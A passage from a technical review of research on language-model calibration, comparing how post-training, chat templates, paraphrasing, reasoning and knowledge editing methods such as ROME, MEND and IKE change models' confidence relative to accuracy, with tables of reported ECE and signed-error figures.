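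The prompts differed slightly within each pair because the post-trained model also got written instructions about format. Some models, especially Qwen models, wrote out their reasoning even when a mathematics prompt asked for a short answer, so Nakkiran and colleagues removed the longer replies to those prompts. Calibration error can depend heavily on format. For the post-trained Qwen3-32B on OpenMathInstruct-2, it was 0.077, 0.342 and 0.924 for the three styles of reply. An error of 0.924 is possible only if the model is nearly certain of its answers and almost all of them are wrong. A single calibration figure for a post-trained model can therefore mislead if it is reported without the prompt format.

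#### Underconfidence after written reasoning

Base models became underconfident in mathematics when they reasoned step by step. On GSM8K, the most common answer was right for almost every question, but it often made up only a modest majority of the replies or less. If 60% of a model's replies to each question reach the right answer and the rest scatter over various wrong ones, its confidence is 0.60, but the most common answer is always right, so the signed error (confidence minus accuracy) is −0.40.

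This underconfidence depends partly on what counts as the model's answer. In the same example, a user who reads a single reply gets the right answer 60% of the time, so a confidence of 0.60 is exactly right for that reply. It is too low only for the answer chosen by a vote over many replies. A developer who wants to use agreement between samples as confidence has to decide whether the user will see a single reply or the answer chosen by vote.

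Post-trained models that reasoned were underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on the harder problems of OpenMathInstruct-2. Post-training therefore doesn't make models overconfident on every kind of question, even when the style of reply is the same.

Nakkiran and colleagues also tested whether base models that can learn to predict their own answers are better calibrated. They trained adapters on Qwen2.5 models of five sizes, one for each of three styles of reply on GSM8K, which gave 15 cases. Where the adapter predicted the model's answers well, the model was well calibrated. Predictions were poor and calibration errors were large when the models wrote out their reasoning, and when the smallest model answered in full sentences. The experiment supports their account of base models but doesn't test why post-trained models become overconfident.

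#### Training and the chat template

In ordinary use, a post-trained model differs from its base model in both its weights and its prompt format. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, separated the two by running post-trained models with and without the chat template. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects, and took confidence from the probabilities of the option letters. The ECE values were:

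| Model | Base | Post-trained, no template | Post-trained, with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Post-training raised the average ECE by 0.131 and the template added another 0.027, so most of the increase came from the change in weights. The proportions varied between models, and for Llama 3.1 8B the template had almost as large an effect as the training.

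The training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and the template raised it by 1.1, but calibration got worse. Higher accuracy alone would have reduced overconfidence, so confidence must have risen considerably more than accuracy.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues write that they scored the probabilities of all four options, but their figures fit a calculation on the top answer alone. With the template, Gemma 3 4B was wrong on 41.9% of questions. If it had been certain every time, its ECE would have been 0.419 for the top answer but only about 0.21 over all four options, because most options with a probability near zero are wrong and so add little error. The value in the table is 0.421. This doesn't affect the comparison between columns, but it matters when comparing these values with those from another study.

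They also asked for confidence directly, as the probability of "true" when the model judges an answer, as a percentage, or as a phrase from "very low" to "very high". With each method, every base model was better calibrated than its post-trained version with the template. The base models' percentages were still poorly calibrated, with an ECE between 0.17 and 0.52.

Format also affects measurements of discrimination. Xie and colleagues measured Gemma 3 4B's confidence on BoolQ questions by the raw probability of its answer, and found an AUROC of 0.457, which is worse than chance. Normalising over the permitted answers raised it to 0.788. For GLM-4-9B, another released model, normalising only lowered the AUROC from 0.833 to 0.826. A lower AUROC for raw probabilities after post-training may therefore come from format alone.

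#### Sensitivity to paraphrase

Good calibration over a whole test is weak evidence that a model will give the same confidence when someone rewords a question. In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B on 1,000 questions from TriviaQA and 1,000 from Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. For each question they sampled 12 answers, either all from one wording or two from each of six paraphrases. They measured uncertainty by how widely the answers spread in a numerical representation of meaning. They call their results calibration, but they report AUROC, which measures discrimination.

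| | One wording, 12 answers | Six paraphrases, 2 answers each |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, base | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| TriviaQA, chat | 0.792 | 0.836 |
| Natural Questions, base | 0.778 | 0.779 |
| Natural Questions, chat | 0.681 | 0.731 |

When only one wording was used, the chat model's AUROC was 0.083 lower than the base model's on TriviaQA and 0.097 lower on Natural Questions. Paraphrasing closed about half of each gap and hardly changed the base model's AUROC.

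Cox and colleagues also measured how much of the total spread came from differences between paraphrases. With two paraphrases and six answers to each, they expected a share of about 17% from a model that ignores wording. On Natural Questions the share was 25.5% for the base model and 32.1% for the chat model, so both were sensitive to wording, the chat model more so. The researchers suggest that post-training makes a model overfit to particular strings of tokens.

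Sharpened probabilities could explain part of the result. If a chat model gives its top answer a probability of 0.99 on one question and 0.999 on another, all twelve samples will usually give the top answer on both, so the two questions tie despite their different probabilities. Cox and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which makes such ties more common. Rewording the question can produce different answers and break the tie. A low AUROC from a dozen samples may therefore mean that there are too few samples to show the ordering of the questions, or that post-training has damaged that ordering. The gap that remained after paraphrasing could have either cause.

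### Confidence in an answer presented as the model's own

The chat template also marks whether the user or the assistant gave an answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested whether this affects confidence by placing the same answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's turn and asking the model how likely the answer was to be correct. On MMLU they did this for all four options of every question. The six post-trained models were more confident when the answer appeared in the assistant's turn. The average difference was 0.158 for the probability of "true", 0.181 for percentages and 0.268 for phrases.

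Exactly one of a question's four options is right, so the confidences for them should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, they added up to 198–315% when the answer was in the assistant's turn and 135–243% when it was in the user's turn. The models were overconfident in both cases, and more so when the answer appeared to be their own.

GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern, with differences of 0.076, 0.112 and 0.222 for the three methods. The effect also appeared on open-ended tasks. On GSM8K, when the answer was in the assistant's turn, the probability of "true" was 0.195 higher on average and the ECE was 0.142 higher. The size of the effect varied widely between models. For Gemma 3 27B, the difference in the probability of "true" was only 0.022 and not statistically significant.

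Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an ownership bias. They suggest that the model treats having given an answer as evidence for that answer. They contrast it with sycophancy, models' tendency to agree with users, which would raise confidence in the user's answers instead.

In ordinary use, such an inference would be partly justified. If a model answers 73% of four-option questions correctly, an option it chooses is right 73% of the time, while a randomly selected option is right 25% of the time. The MMLU experiment removes this link between appearing in the assistant's turn and being correct, because it places every option there, including those the model would have rejected. Some of the extra confidence on MMLU may therefore come from a rule that works well when the assistant's turn contains the model's own answer. The open-ended tests are closer to ordinary use, so the higher ECE there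 is stronger evidence of a harmful bias.

The two prompts in the percentage test also differed in wording, with one asking about "your answer" and the other about "the answer", and with different opening instructions. The experiment therefore measures the combined effect of the turn and the wording. It also can't show how much of the effect came from post-training, because it compares two prompts for the same post-trained model.

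### Reasoning models and the disagreement over supervised fine-tuning

The matched experiments suggest that SFT preserves or improves calibration. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion about models trained to reason at length before answering in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* They compared released reasoning models with related models that don't reason in this way. To assess calibration on TriviaQA, they measured confidence by the agreement among ten sampled replies per question. The table gives the values before and after training. The ECE values before training were calculated from the differences they report.

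| Reasoning model | Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | SFT, then reinforcement learning | 68.1% to 70.8% | 0.146 to 0.120 |
| DeepMath-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 54.5% to 34.4% | 0.114 to 0.156 |
| Qwen3-14B | SFT only | 60.6% to 62.3% | 0.110 to 0.183 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | SFT only | 64.3% to 58.6% | 0.112 to 0.127 |

Yao and colleagues conclude that SFT alone and reinforcement learning alone both worsen calibration, while the full sequence improves it. The test set has 17,944 questions, so the choice of questions is unlikely to explain these differences. It is less certain that other models would behave the same way, because the evidence that the full sequence helps comes from one pair of models. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't train any of the models, so they couldn't control the data, the number of steps or the other settings.

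Their results can still be compatible with the good results for SFT, because these studies use "SFT" for very different kinds of training. Xie and colleagues trained on correct labels from the same benchmarks they tested on. The SFT-only reasoning models learned to imitate long chains of reasoning from a stronger model. Developers mostly build such models for mathematics, logic and code, while TriviaQA tests recall of facts. The theory predicts calibration after SFT only on questions like the training examples, so worse calibration on trivia doesn't contradict it.

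The style of reply also changed. The base models answered directly after seeing three example questions, while the reasoning models first wrote out a long argument. Nakkiran and colleagues found that written reasoning disturbed the calibration of base models in mathematics even with their weights unchanged. They tested TriviaQA only with direct answers. Comparing a base model that answers directly with a fine-tuned model that reasons can't separate the effect of SFT from that of reasoning.

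The stronger model's reasoning may also contain facts that the smaller model hasn't learned. Training on such facts could explain some of the miscalibration in the SFT-only models, but Yao and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

The number of samples also affects the measurements. Suppose a model divides its replies evenly between two answers, so that its true confidence is 0.50. The share of the more common answer averages 0.62 in ten samples and 0.56 in fifty, because chance usually gives one answer a lead. Ten samples make an uncertain model look more confident than it is, which may be one reason the base models in Yao and colleagues' study had an ECE of 0.11 or more, while Nakkiran and colleagues found base models well calibrated on the same dataset. The effect is much smaller for a model that nearly always repeats the same answer. If training made a model more certain, using ten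 samples would inflate the error measured before training more than the error measured after it, and calibration could have worsened by more than the measured change.

The effect of fine-tuning also depends on how well calibrated the model was beforehand. Xie and colleagues began with a chat model whose ECE was 0.163, so SFT had a large error to remove. A base model that is already calibrated can hardly improve, and any mismatch between the new examples and the test can only make it worse. This also helps reconcile the reinforcement learning results. GRPO lowered the ECE of a model that was already almost certain of its answers, because accuracy was the main thing left to change. DeepMath-Zero started from a base model, which had room to become overconfident.

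DeepMath-Zero is a poor test of sharpening, however, because it also lost 20 percentage points of accuracy. Yao and colleagues found that 14.7% of its wrong replies on TriviaQA kept repeating the same flawed reasoning, in some cases until the model ran out of space. In another 4.3%, the final answer didn't match the reasoning before it. The corresponding figures for GLM-4-Z1-32B were 5.8% and 1.0%. Such failures reduce accuracy and can change how often the sampled answers agree, so the higher ECE needn't come from the reward pushing the model toward certainty.

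The amount of change in the weights doesn't explain the results either. On average, GLM-4-Z1-32B's weights had moved nearly 300 times as far from their base-model values as DeepMath-Zero's had, yet GLM-4-Z1-32B was the only one of the four models whose calibration improved.

Sharpening could explain that improvement. If SFT on long reasoning leaves a model underconfident, as base models were when they wrote out their reasoning in mathematics, reinforcement learning would raise its confidence towards its accuracy. Testing this would require measuring the signed error of GLM-4-Z1-32B after SFT and again after reinforcement learning. Yao and colleagues report only the ECE of the finished model and its base version, so the explanation is still a conjecture.

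## Measurements on edited facts

Hasegawa and colleagues report that models tend to be underconfident after a knowledge edit, whereas post-trained models are usually overconfident.

The experiments covered ten models with 3 to 8 billion parameters: five base models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, and their chat or instruct versions. The editing methods were ROME, which rewrites one layer, MEND, which converts a training gradient into a weight update, and IKE, which only adds the new fact to the prompt. The facts came from two datasets, and the edit target is false in both. WikiData counterfact has 837 test edits, with prompts that are sentences for the model to complete. ZsRE has 1,301, with prompts that are questions followed by "The answer is".

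The study scored each unedited model on the old, true answer and each edited model on the edit target, using both the exact edit prompt and a paraphrase. Confidence in a multi-token answer was the product of its token probabilities. On WikiData, ROME lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) on the edit prompt for eight of the ten models, and IKE lowered it for nine. But on paraphrases, ECE rose for six models after ROME and for seven after IKE.

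### Mean confidence before and after ROME

The published tables give accuracy and signed error, and adding the two gives the mean confidence. After ROME edits to Llama3-8B, accuracy on the edited prompts was 0.986 and the signed error was −0.045, so mean confidence was 0.941. On paraphrases, accuracy was 0.690 and mean confidence 0.547. The same calculation for all ten models on the WikiData paraphrases gives these values before and after ROME:

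| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 0.184 to 0.529 | 0.152 to 0.425 | −0.032 to −0.104 |
| Llama2-7B-chat | 0.216 to 0.403 | 0.320 to 0.433 | +0.104 to +0.030 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.000 to 0.671 | 0.076 to 0.528 | +0.076 to −0.143 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.000 to 0.590 | 0.132 to 0.509 | +0.132 to −0.081 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.250 to 0.690 | 0.127 to 0.547 | −0.123 to −0.143 |
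| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 0.205 to 0.642 | 0.243 to 0.556 | +0.038 to −0.086 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 0.125 to 0.673 | 0.094 to 0.516 | −0.031 to −0.157 |
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.164 to 0.652 | 0.148 to 0.526 | −0.016 to −0.126 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.178 to 0.379 | 0.163 to 0.358 | −0.015 to −0.021 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.206 to 0.439 | 0.259 to 0.434 | +0.053 to −0.005 |

The signed error fell for every model, by 0.10 on average, and nine of the ten ended up underconfident. This fits the explanation that, with ROME, a paraphrase receives only part of the change made at the edited prompt. That partial change is often large enough to make the edit target the top answer, but not large enough to make it very probable.

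That account also predicts confident wrong answers on paraphrases that the edit misses, because the old answer keeps its high probability there. The results for Llama3-8B show little sign of this. Its ECE on paraphrases was 0.143, the same size as its signed error, which is possible only if confidence is no higher than accuracy in any bin. One likely reason is that the model's mean confidence on these paraphrases was only 0.127 before the edit, so few of the old answers had a high probability to begin with.

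### How much of the underconfidence comes from editing

Llama3-8B's accuracy on the edited prompts was 0.986, so it could be overconfident by at most 0.014. A small negative signed error on these prompts is therefore weak evidence of a problem.

Both Qwen models were limited in the opposite direction, because their accuracy before editing was exactly zero and they could only be overconfident. They had the largest falls in signed error after editing. The zero may be due to answer formatting rather than missing knowledge, since the other eight models answered between 12% and 25% of the same paraphrases correctly. Without the Qwen models, the average fall in signed error is 0.07.

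Paraphrases are a fairer test because accuracy on them after editing was 0.690, which leaves room for overconfidence of up to 0.31. Llama3-8B was already underconfident on paraphrases before editing. Editing raised its confidence by 0.42 and its accuracy by 0.44, so its signed error went from −0.123 to −0.143. Each of these two values has a standard error of about 0.011, so the change of 0.020 could be chance.

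Hasegawa and colleagues calculated confidence by multiplying token probabilities, which also lowers it for long answers. Suppose an edit target has three tokens and the model gives each one a probability of 0.85. If the model always takes the most likely token, it writes the target every time, but its confidence is only 0.61, compared with 0.85 for a one-token target with the same token probability. The old and new answers can differ in length, as "United States of America" and "Syria" do, so part of a before-and-after difference in confidence may come from length alone.

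The product also covers only one wording of the answer. Suppose a model's confidence in the meaning of its answers matches its accuracy, but a fifth of that probability always goes to other wordings. Its confidence in the wording it writes is then 80% of its accuracy, so it looks underconfident by 0.04 when its accuracy is 0.20 and by 0.14 when its accuracy is 0.69. The gap more than triples, although the model's confidence in the meaning is equally well calibrated in both cases.

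In three of the four base models outside the Qwen family, mean confidence on paraphrases stayed at a roughly constant share of accuracy. The share went from 83% to 80% for Llama2-7B, from 75% to 77% for Llama3.2-3B and from 92% to 94% for Mistral-7B. A constant discount could therefore explain why their underconfidence grew, even if the edit did no harm. It can't explain the results for Llama3-8B, where the share rose from 51% to 79%, or for the post-trained versions, where it fell (from 119% to 87% for Llama3-8B-Instruct, for example).

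#### The same shift without any change to the weights

IKE lowered the signed error on paraphrases for nine of the ten models on each dataset. The average change on WikiData was −0.12, slightly larger than for ROME. IKE doesn't change the weights, so a model can become underconfident after an edit without damage to the network.

Bi, Wang and colleagues (2024) show in *Decoding by Contrasting Knowledge* that a model can prefer a new fact in the prompt by only a small margin. They recorded the logits of the first tokens of the old and new answers in Llama2-7B-chat. In one case, they stated in the prompt that the official language of the United Kingdom is Italian, and asked for the official language of the magazine *Screen International*'s home country. The logit of "Italian" rose from 10.46 to 20.18, while that of "English" fell only from 20.22 to 19.88. The model answered "Italian", but because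 the logits differed by only 0.30, the probability of that token can't have been above 0.58.

In another case, the prompt stated that the official language of France is English. The edit failed, as "French" still led "English" by 0.52. Bi and colleagues call such facts "stubborn knowledge". Adding the new fact to the prompt usually raised the new answer's logit greatly and either left the old answer's logit unchanged or lowered it somewhat. When the old answer starts with a very high logit, even a successful edit of this kind can leave the model almost evenly divided between the two answers.

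The gap is sometimes larger. When the prompt stated that the creator of a television series was a citizen of Bulgaria, the logit for "Bulgaria" was 6.3 higher than the logit for the old answer. If those had been the only two possible tokens, "Bulgaria" would have had a probability of 0.998.

### Failed edits and overconfidence

Most exceptions to underconfidence occur where edits often failed. After MEND edits, the models gave the edit target on only 1% to 48% of the WikiData paraphrases, and eight of the ten models were overconfident. Llama3-8B-Instruct, for example, had a mean confidence of 0.523 and an accuracy of 0.329. MEND worked much better on ZsRE, with accuracies between 40% and 84%. The signed error fell for all ten models on that dataset, and eight were underconfident.

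Even on the edited prompts themselves, only 57% of ROME's WikiData edits succeeded in Mistral-7B and 63% in its instruct version. Both models were overconfident on those prompts, by 0.048 and 0.041. IKE did worst with Llama3.2-3B-Instruct on the ZsRE paraphrases, where accuracy was 0.417 and mean confidence was 0.621.

Hasegawa and colleagues therefore limit their claim to successfully edited models. That restriction makes underconfidence more likely, because the more often the target is the top answer, the less overconfident the model can be. A user who doesn't know whether an edit worked still has to consider both overconfidence and underconfidence.

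Some entries in the tables are also unreliable. For ROME on the edited ZsRE prompts, the signed error of +0.055 for Qwen2.5-7B would require an impossible mean confidence of 1.038. The signed error of −0.074 for Llama3-8B-Instruct is larger in magnitude than its ECE of 0.038, which is impossible if both use the same bins. For IKE on the WikiData paraphrases, Llama3.2-3B and its instruct version have the same accuracy, ECE and signed error, which suggests a copying mistake. None of these entries concerns ROME on paraphrases, where the evidence for the shift is clearest.

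### Whether post-training offsets the effect of editing

Hasegawa and colleagues treat the chat and instruct versions as models trained with RLHF. They argue that RLHF raises confidence and editing lowers it, so the two effects can cancel. After ROME edits, the signed error on the WikiData paraphrases was closer to zero for the post-trained version in all five pairs.

Before editing, the recovered confidence of each post-trained model was between 0.05 and 0.17 higher than that of its base model. After ROME, the two differed by at most 0.02 in four of the five pairs. The post-trained models in those pairs had smaller signed errors mainly because they were less accurate. For example, Llama2-7B-chat had a mean confidence of 0.433, compared with 0.425 for its base model, but it gave the edit target on 40% of paraphrases, compared with 53% for the base model.

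Only the Mistral pair fits the claim of higher confidence after editing. Its instruct version was 0.076 more confident and 0.060 more accurate than the base model. The results for IKE are also mixed, since Llama3-8B-Instruct was more underconfident than its base model.

### High confidence where the edit target is wrong

Zhang and colleagues studied overfitting in edited models and found that the models give the edit target too much probability, which seems to contradict the underconfidence result. Their main test used questions that depend on the edited fact but have a different answer. For example, if an edit makes Steve Jobs the founder of Microsoft, a model asked which college the founder of Microsoft attended should name the college Jobs attended, not answer "Steve Jobs".

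They had 822 such questions. The table gives the average probabilities before and after ROME edits, followed by the share of questions on which the correct answer was more probable than the edit target.

| Model | Edit target (wrong) | Correct answer | Correct answer ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.3% to 23.3% | 4.2% to 11.8% | 93% to 46% |
| GPT-J | 0.3% to 41.0% | 5.2% to 18.0% | 94% to 35% |
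| Llama-2-7B | 1.8% to 21.7% | 9.3% to 25.0% | 86% to 64% |

The correct answer gained probability in all three models, so the edits helped them use the new fact, but the edit target gained more. The edit target is never the correct answer to these questions, so its average probability equals its signed error, which was +0.41 for GPT-J.

These results are compatible with underconfidence on paraphrases because the two studies used different kinds of question. In both cases, the name of the edited subject triggers the change, whether or not the edit target answers the question. The model therefore gives the target too little probability on paraphrases and too much on follow-on questions. Suppose the target has a probability of 0.55 on paraphrases, where it is always right, and 0.41 on an equal number of follow-on questions, where it is always wrong. Its average probability is 0.48 and it is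 right half the time, so the signed error is only −0.02, although the probabilities are far off on both kinds of question.

Edits that reduce overfitting can do worse on paraphrases. In GPT-J, MEND gave the wrong target an average probability of only 3.9% on the follow-on questions, but the new answer was more probable than the old one on just 54% of paraphrases, compared with 99% for ROME. When Zhang and colleagues added paraphrases of each new fact to MEMIT's optimisation, results on paraphrases improved but overfitting increased. Adding other facts about the same subject reduced overfitting, probably because the optimisation then had to distinguish between questions.

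### What counts as correct after a false edit

These experiments count an answer as correct if it matches the edit target, but people who rely on the model usually want to know whether its answers are true.

For false edits, judging a model's answers by the edit targets and judging them by the facts give opposite results. After ROME, Llama3-8B had a mean confidence of 0.941 on the edited WikiData prompts. Judged by the edit targets, its accuracy was 0.986, so it was underconfident by 0.045. Because all those targets are false, at most 1.4% of its answers could be true, so judged by the facts it was overconfident by at least 0.927. On paraphrases, it was underconfident by 0.143 judged by the edit targets and overconfident by at least 0.237 judged by the facts.

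Raising the model's confidence to match its success at giving the edit target would therefore make its confidence about the world even less accurate. But lower confidence on paraphrases is a problem when an edit is true. Hasegawa and colleagues give the example of a help service that answers automatically only above a confidence threshold and sends other questions to a person. An underconfident model would send the person many questions it could have answered correctly.

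The two standards agree when an edit replaces an error with a true fact, but there is less evidence about such edits. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) observe that almost all evaluations change true answers to false ones. They also cite earlier work that found inserting falsehoods easier than correcting a model's mistakes. Confidence measured after false edits may therefore be a poor guide to confidence after real corrections.

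High confidence at the edited prompt is also weak evidence that a model treats the new statement as a fact. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and Dumas, 2025) tested whether inserted facts carry over to related questions, survive direct challenge and have internal representations similar to those of genuine knowledge. Prompting and edits to specific parts of the network did poorly. Fine-tuning on many generated documents consistent with the new fact often succeeded, but facts that contradicted basic knowledge of the world remained fragile. A false fact successfully inserted through such fine-tuning would leave a model confidently wrong on a wider range of questions.

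### Comparison with a Bayesian reasoner

A model's confidence can also be compared with the confidence that the available evidence supports. Nobody can calculate the latter for ordinary language models, because the training text is too large and its claims depend on one another in unknown ways. Hase and colleagues therefore built a small artificial world in which they could calculate it.

To train a transformer with 83 million parameters, researchers generated 204 million tokens of simple sentences about 100,000 facts, using entities and relations from Wikidata. They made some sentences wrong on purpose, so the model had to weigh conflicting evidence. Some facts also made others more likely. For example, a person's education made certain occupations more likely. The researchers then compared the transformer's probabilities with those of a Bayesian model based on counts of the same sentences.

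For a basic fact, such as where someone studied, the Bayesian model starts by treating every possible answer as equally likely. If there are K possible answers, and n of the N sentences about that fact give answer o, the probability of o is

$$p(o) = \frac{1+n}{K+N}$$

Suppose there are ten possible schools, and eight sentences name one school for a person while two name another. A school that no sentence names then has a probability of 1/20, or 0.05. One new sentence naming it raises this to 2/21, or 0.095, while 360 raise it to 0.95 and 1,000 to 0.981. The right confidence after an edit therefore depends on how much evidence the edit represents. An ordinary editing request contains only a prompt and a target, so it doesn't specify the amount of evidence.

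For each of their 5,000 test cases, Hase and colleagues counted an edit as either 1,000 observations or the smallest number that brought its probability to at least 0.95.

The Bayesian model then revises the facts that depend on the edited one:

$$p(\text{occupation}) = \sum_{\text{school}} p(\text{occupation} \mid \text{school})\,p(\text{school})$$

If 60% of people from the new school are politicians, compared with 10% from the other schools, an edited model that gives the new school a probability of 0.95 should give "politician" a probability of 0.575. If it still gives "politician" a probability of 0.10, that is inconsistent with its new answer about the school.

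The researchers edited the transformer by fine-tuning a small adapter, which they report is competitive with ROME. The table shows the average absolute difference between the transformer's probabilities and the Bayesian ones.

| | Edited fact | Related fact about the same subject |
|---|---|---|
| All edits, before | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| All edits, after | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| Edits that should change the related answer, before | 0.20 | 0.34 |
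| Edits that should change the related answer, after | 0.04 | 0.59 |

The model's probability for the edited fact was close to the rational one. This part of the test is easy to pass, because when the evidence supports a probability of at least 0.95, a method that pushes every target close to 1 is off by no more than 0.05. A harder test would include edits backed by one or two observations, where the right probability might be 0.10 or 0.30.

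When an edit changed the Bayesian model's answer about a related fact, the edited language model gave the new answer only 1% of the time. The edited model was also inconsistent across different forms of the same claim. For example, one edit made "Grace Stone Coates educated at san salvador university" probable but didn't make the same sentence followed by "is true" probable. Across all edits, the average inconsistency between such pairs rose from 0.40 to 0.52.

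The transformer was far smaller than the models in the other studies, and even before editing it had not learned the meaning of words such as "and" and "not". In a larger model, an edit might affect more related sentences. The experiment still shows that an edit can give almost exactly the right confidence in one sentence while leaving the model's other probabilities essentially unchanged.

#### Confidence in probabilities and in words

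The confidence a model states in words can differ from its token probabilities. For example, a model may assign a probability close to 100% to the output "Cowboy Carter, I am 80% sure of it". Hase and colleagues point out that an edit may change only the stated confidence or only the token probabilities.

The signed errors after ROME, MEND and IKE describe only the confidence in token probabilities. An edit can raise the probability of "Cowboy Carter" from 0.80 to 0.95, for example, without changing the confidence expressed in the model's written answers. This distinction matters most for post-trained models, which may have learned to express doubt in words.

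### Questions with several acceptable answers

Some questions have no single right answer for an edit to install. In *One-Shot Calibration via Model Editing*, Qiu, Hakso and colleagues (2026) used commonsense questions that people answered differently, and set each answer's target probability to the share of people who gave it. They counted a model's answer as accurate if it matched any of the human answers.

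They also scored how closely the model's probabilities matched the share of people who gave each answer, with 1 for a perfect match. If people split 60 to 40 between two answers and the model is certain of the first, the score is 0.51. When they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on only the most popular answer to each question, accuracy on the edited questions was 98%, but the score was 0.48. Training on the full set of shares raised the score to 0.81 and accuracy to 100%.

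The paper's own method, SoftEdit, stores a small weight change for each edited question and applies it only when a new question is similar enough. It reached a match of 0.95 and an accuracy of 98%. On reworded questions, accuracy was still 94% but the match fell to 0.72, so confidence was again harder to transfer than the answer.

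## Measurements on facts that were not edited

People who edit a few facts in a model still ask it about everything else. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (Anand, 2026) tested whether a long run of edits changes a model's confidence about facts that were not edited. The paper is a single-author preprint, so its findings need independent confirmation.

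In the main experiment, Anand made 1,000 edits in sequence to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model with 7 billion parameters. The edits came from CounterFact, a standard dataset of false edit targets. Anand then took 500 other facts that shared no subject with the edits and kept the 174 that the unedited model answered correctly and confidently in three prompt formats. Choosing facts this way leaves more room for confidence to fall than to rise, but the control experiments used the same facts.

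### A choice between memory and a document

Each test question came with a short document. Let y_mem be the answer that the unedited model gives to question q without a document, and y_alt a competing answer. For document c, Anand recorded the log-odds between the two:

$$M(q,c) = \log P(y_{\text{alt}} \mid q,c) - \log P(y_{\text{mem}} \mid q,c)$$

If the model gives the competing answer a probability of 0.60 and its remembered answer 0.15, M is log 4, or 1.39. The sign of M shows which answer the model favours, and the size of M serves as the model's confidence in that choice. Both answers stay fixed, so a change in M after editing can't come from a change in their wording or length.

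The test used four kinds of document. The first repeated the answer the model remembered. The other three gave the same competing answer, one as a genuine update, one as a plain but false claim, and one with an unsupported appeal to authority. The model should follow the first two kinds and keep its remembered answer when shown the others. Because the last three differ only in framing, the test measures how well a model responds to that framing, which is a narrower skill than weighing evidence in general.

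The average change in M was a poor summary. In a pilot with an aggressive LoRA setting (LoRA trains a small set of extra weights), the log-odds on false claims fell by 2.70 on average, but the median change was −6.06, because some facts moved up while others moved down. The standard deviation fell from 12.08 to 5.56. Anand therefore reports the spread after editing as a fraction of the spread before, together with the AURC, which is the average error rate as decisions are added in order from the largest absolute value of M to the smallest.

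### Four controls

The first control repeated the whole evaluation without editing the model. The results were identical to the baseline, so the measurement itself adds no drift.

The second added random noise to the same layers, matching the size of the edits' weight changes, to test whether any change of that size would do the same harm. The third applied such noise at five strengths, so that an edited model could be compared with a randomly damaged one. The strongest noise cut accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test to 0.3725.

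The fourth control, shuffled targets, used the usual editing procedure but trained each prompt towards another fact's target. For example, a model might be trained to say that the Space Needle is in the city of "Italian". If this does the same harm as the real edits, the harm probably comes from the training procedure rather than the facts it installs.

With aggressive LoRA, the spread fell to about half its original value after 100 edits, whether or not the targets were shuffled. Anand therefore treats this setting as showing a side effect of fine-tuning. After 1,000 edits, the shuffled targets had wrecked the models, so the comparison was no longer informative. The published list of tested models includes no shuffled version of the gentler LoRA setting that provides the central result, and a similar side effect is possible there.

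### Unchanged test scores and worse ordering

Anand chose the gentle LoRA setting based only on its edit success and its small effect on neighbouring facts. The table shows the results after 1,000 edits. MMLU accuracy, ECE and perplexity describe general performance, while the last two columns describe decisions about the 174 unedited facts. The spread is for false claims.

| Model | MMLU | ECE | Perplexity | Spread | Change in AURC |
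|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.6275 | 0.2962 | 9.80 | 1.000 | 0 |
| Matched noise | 0.6250 | 0.3129 | 9.90 | 0.978 | +0.005 |
| Gentle LoRA | 0.6275 | 0.2987 | 28.96 | 0.640 | +0.107 |
| MEMIT | 0.6050 | 0.3106 | 11.49 | 0.622 | +0.102 |
| Aggressive LoRA | 0.6100 | 0.2662 | 39.23 | 0.460 | +0.124 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.2750 | 0.2734 | 30.70 | 0.534 | +0.164 |

Gentle LoRA left MMLU accuracy unchanged and barely moved the ECE, but it raised the AURC about twenty times as much as matched noise did. Among the most confident quarter of decisions, the error rate rose from 21.7% to 34.2%.

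The ECE comes from MMLU questions and the AURC from decisions about documents. The table shows that a developer who checked accuracy and calibration on MMLU would have found nothing wrong, but it doesn't show that calibration on the document decisions stayed the same.

Every MMLU score in the study is a multiple of 0.0025, which suggests a sample of 400 questions. If so, the model answered 251 questions correctly both before and after the gentle edits, though they may not have been the same questions.

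The bottom row shows that ECE can fall even when a model loses nearly all its ability on a test. AlphaEdit restricts its weight changes to directions meant to spare unrelated knowledge, but here it reduced MMLU accuracy to 0.275, little better than the 0.25 expected from guessing. Its ECE was 0.273, still lower than the unedited model's. Given these two values, mean confidence can't have been above 0.55, and this low confidence kept the gap between confidence and accuracy small.

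#### General damage as an explanation

Gentle LoRA did visibly harm the model in one way, by nearly tripling its perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) on the test text. The typical probability that the model gave to the next token fell from about 10% to 3.5%.

The strongest noise produced a similar perplexity, 25.97, and raised the AURC by 0.088, about four fifths as much as gentle LoRA did. The twentyfold difference therefore depends on comparing models with the same MMLU score or size of weight change. At a similar perplexity the difference is small, although the noise lowered MMLU accuracy far more.

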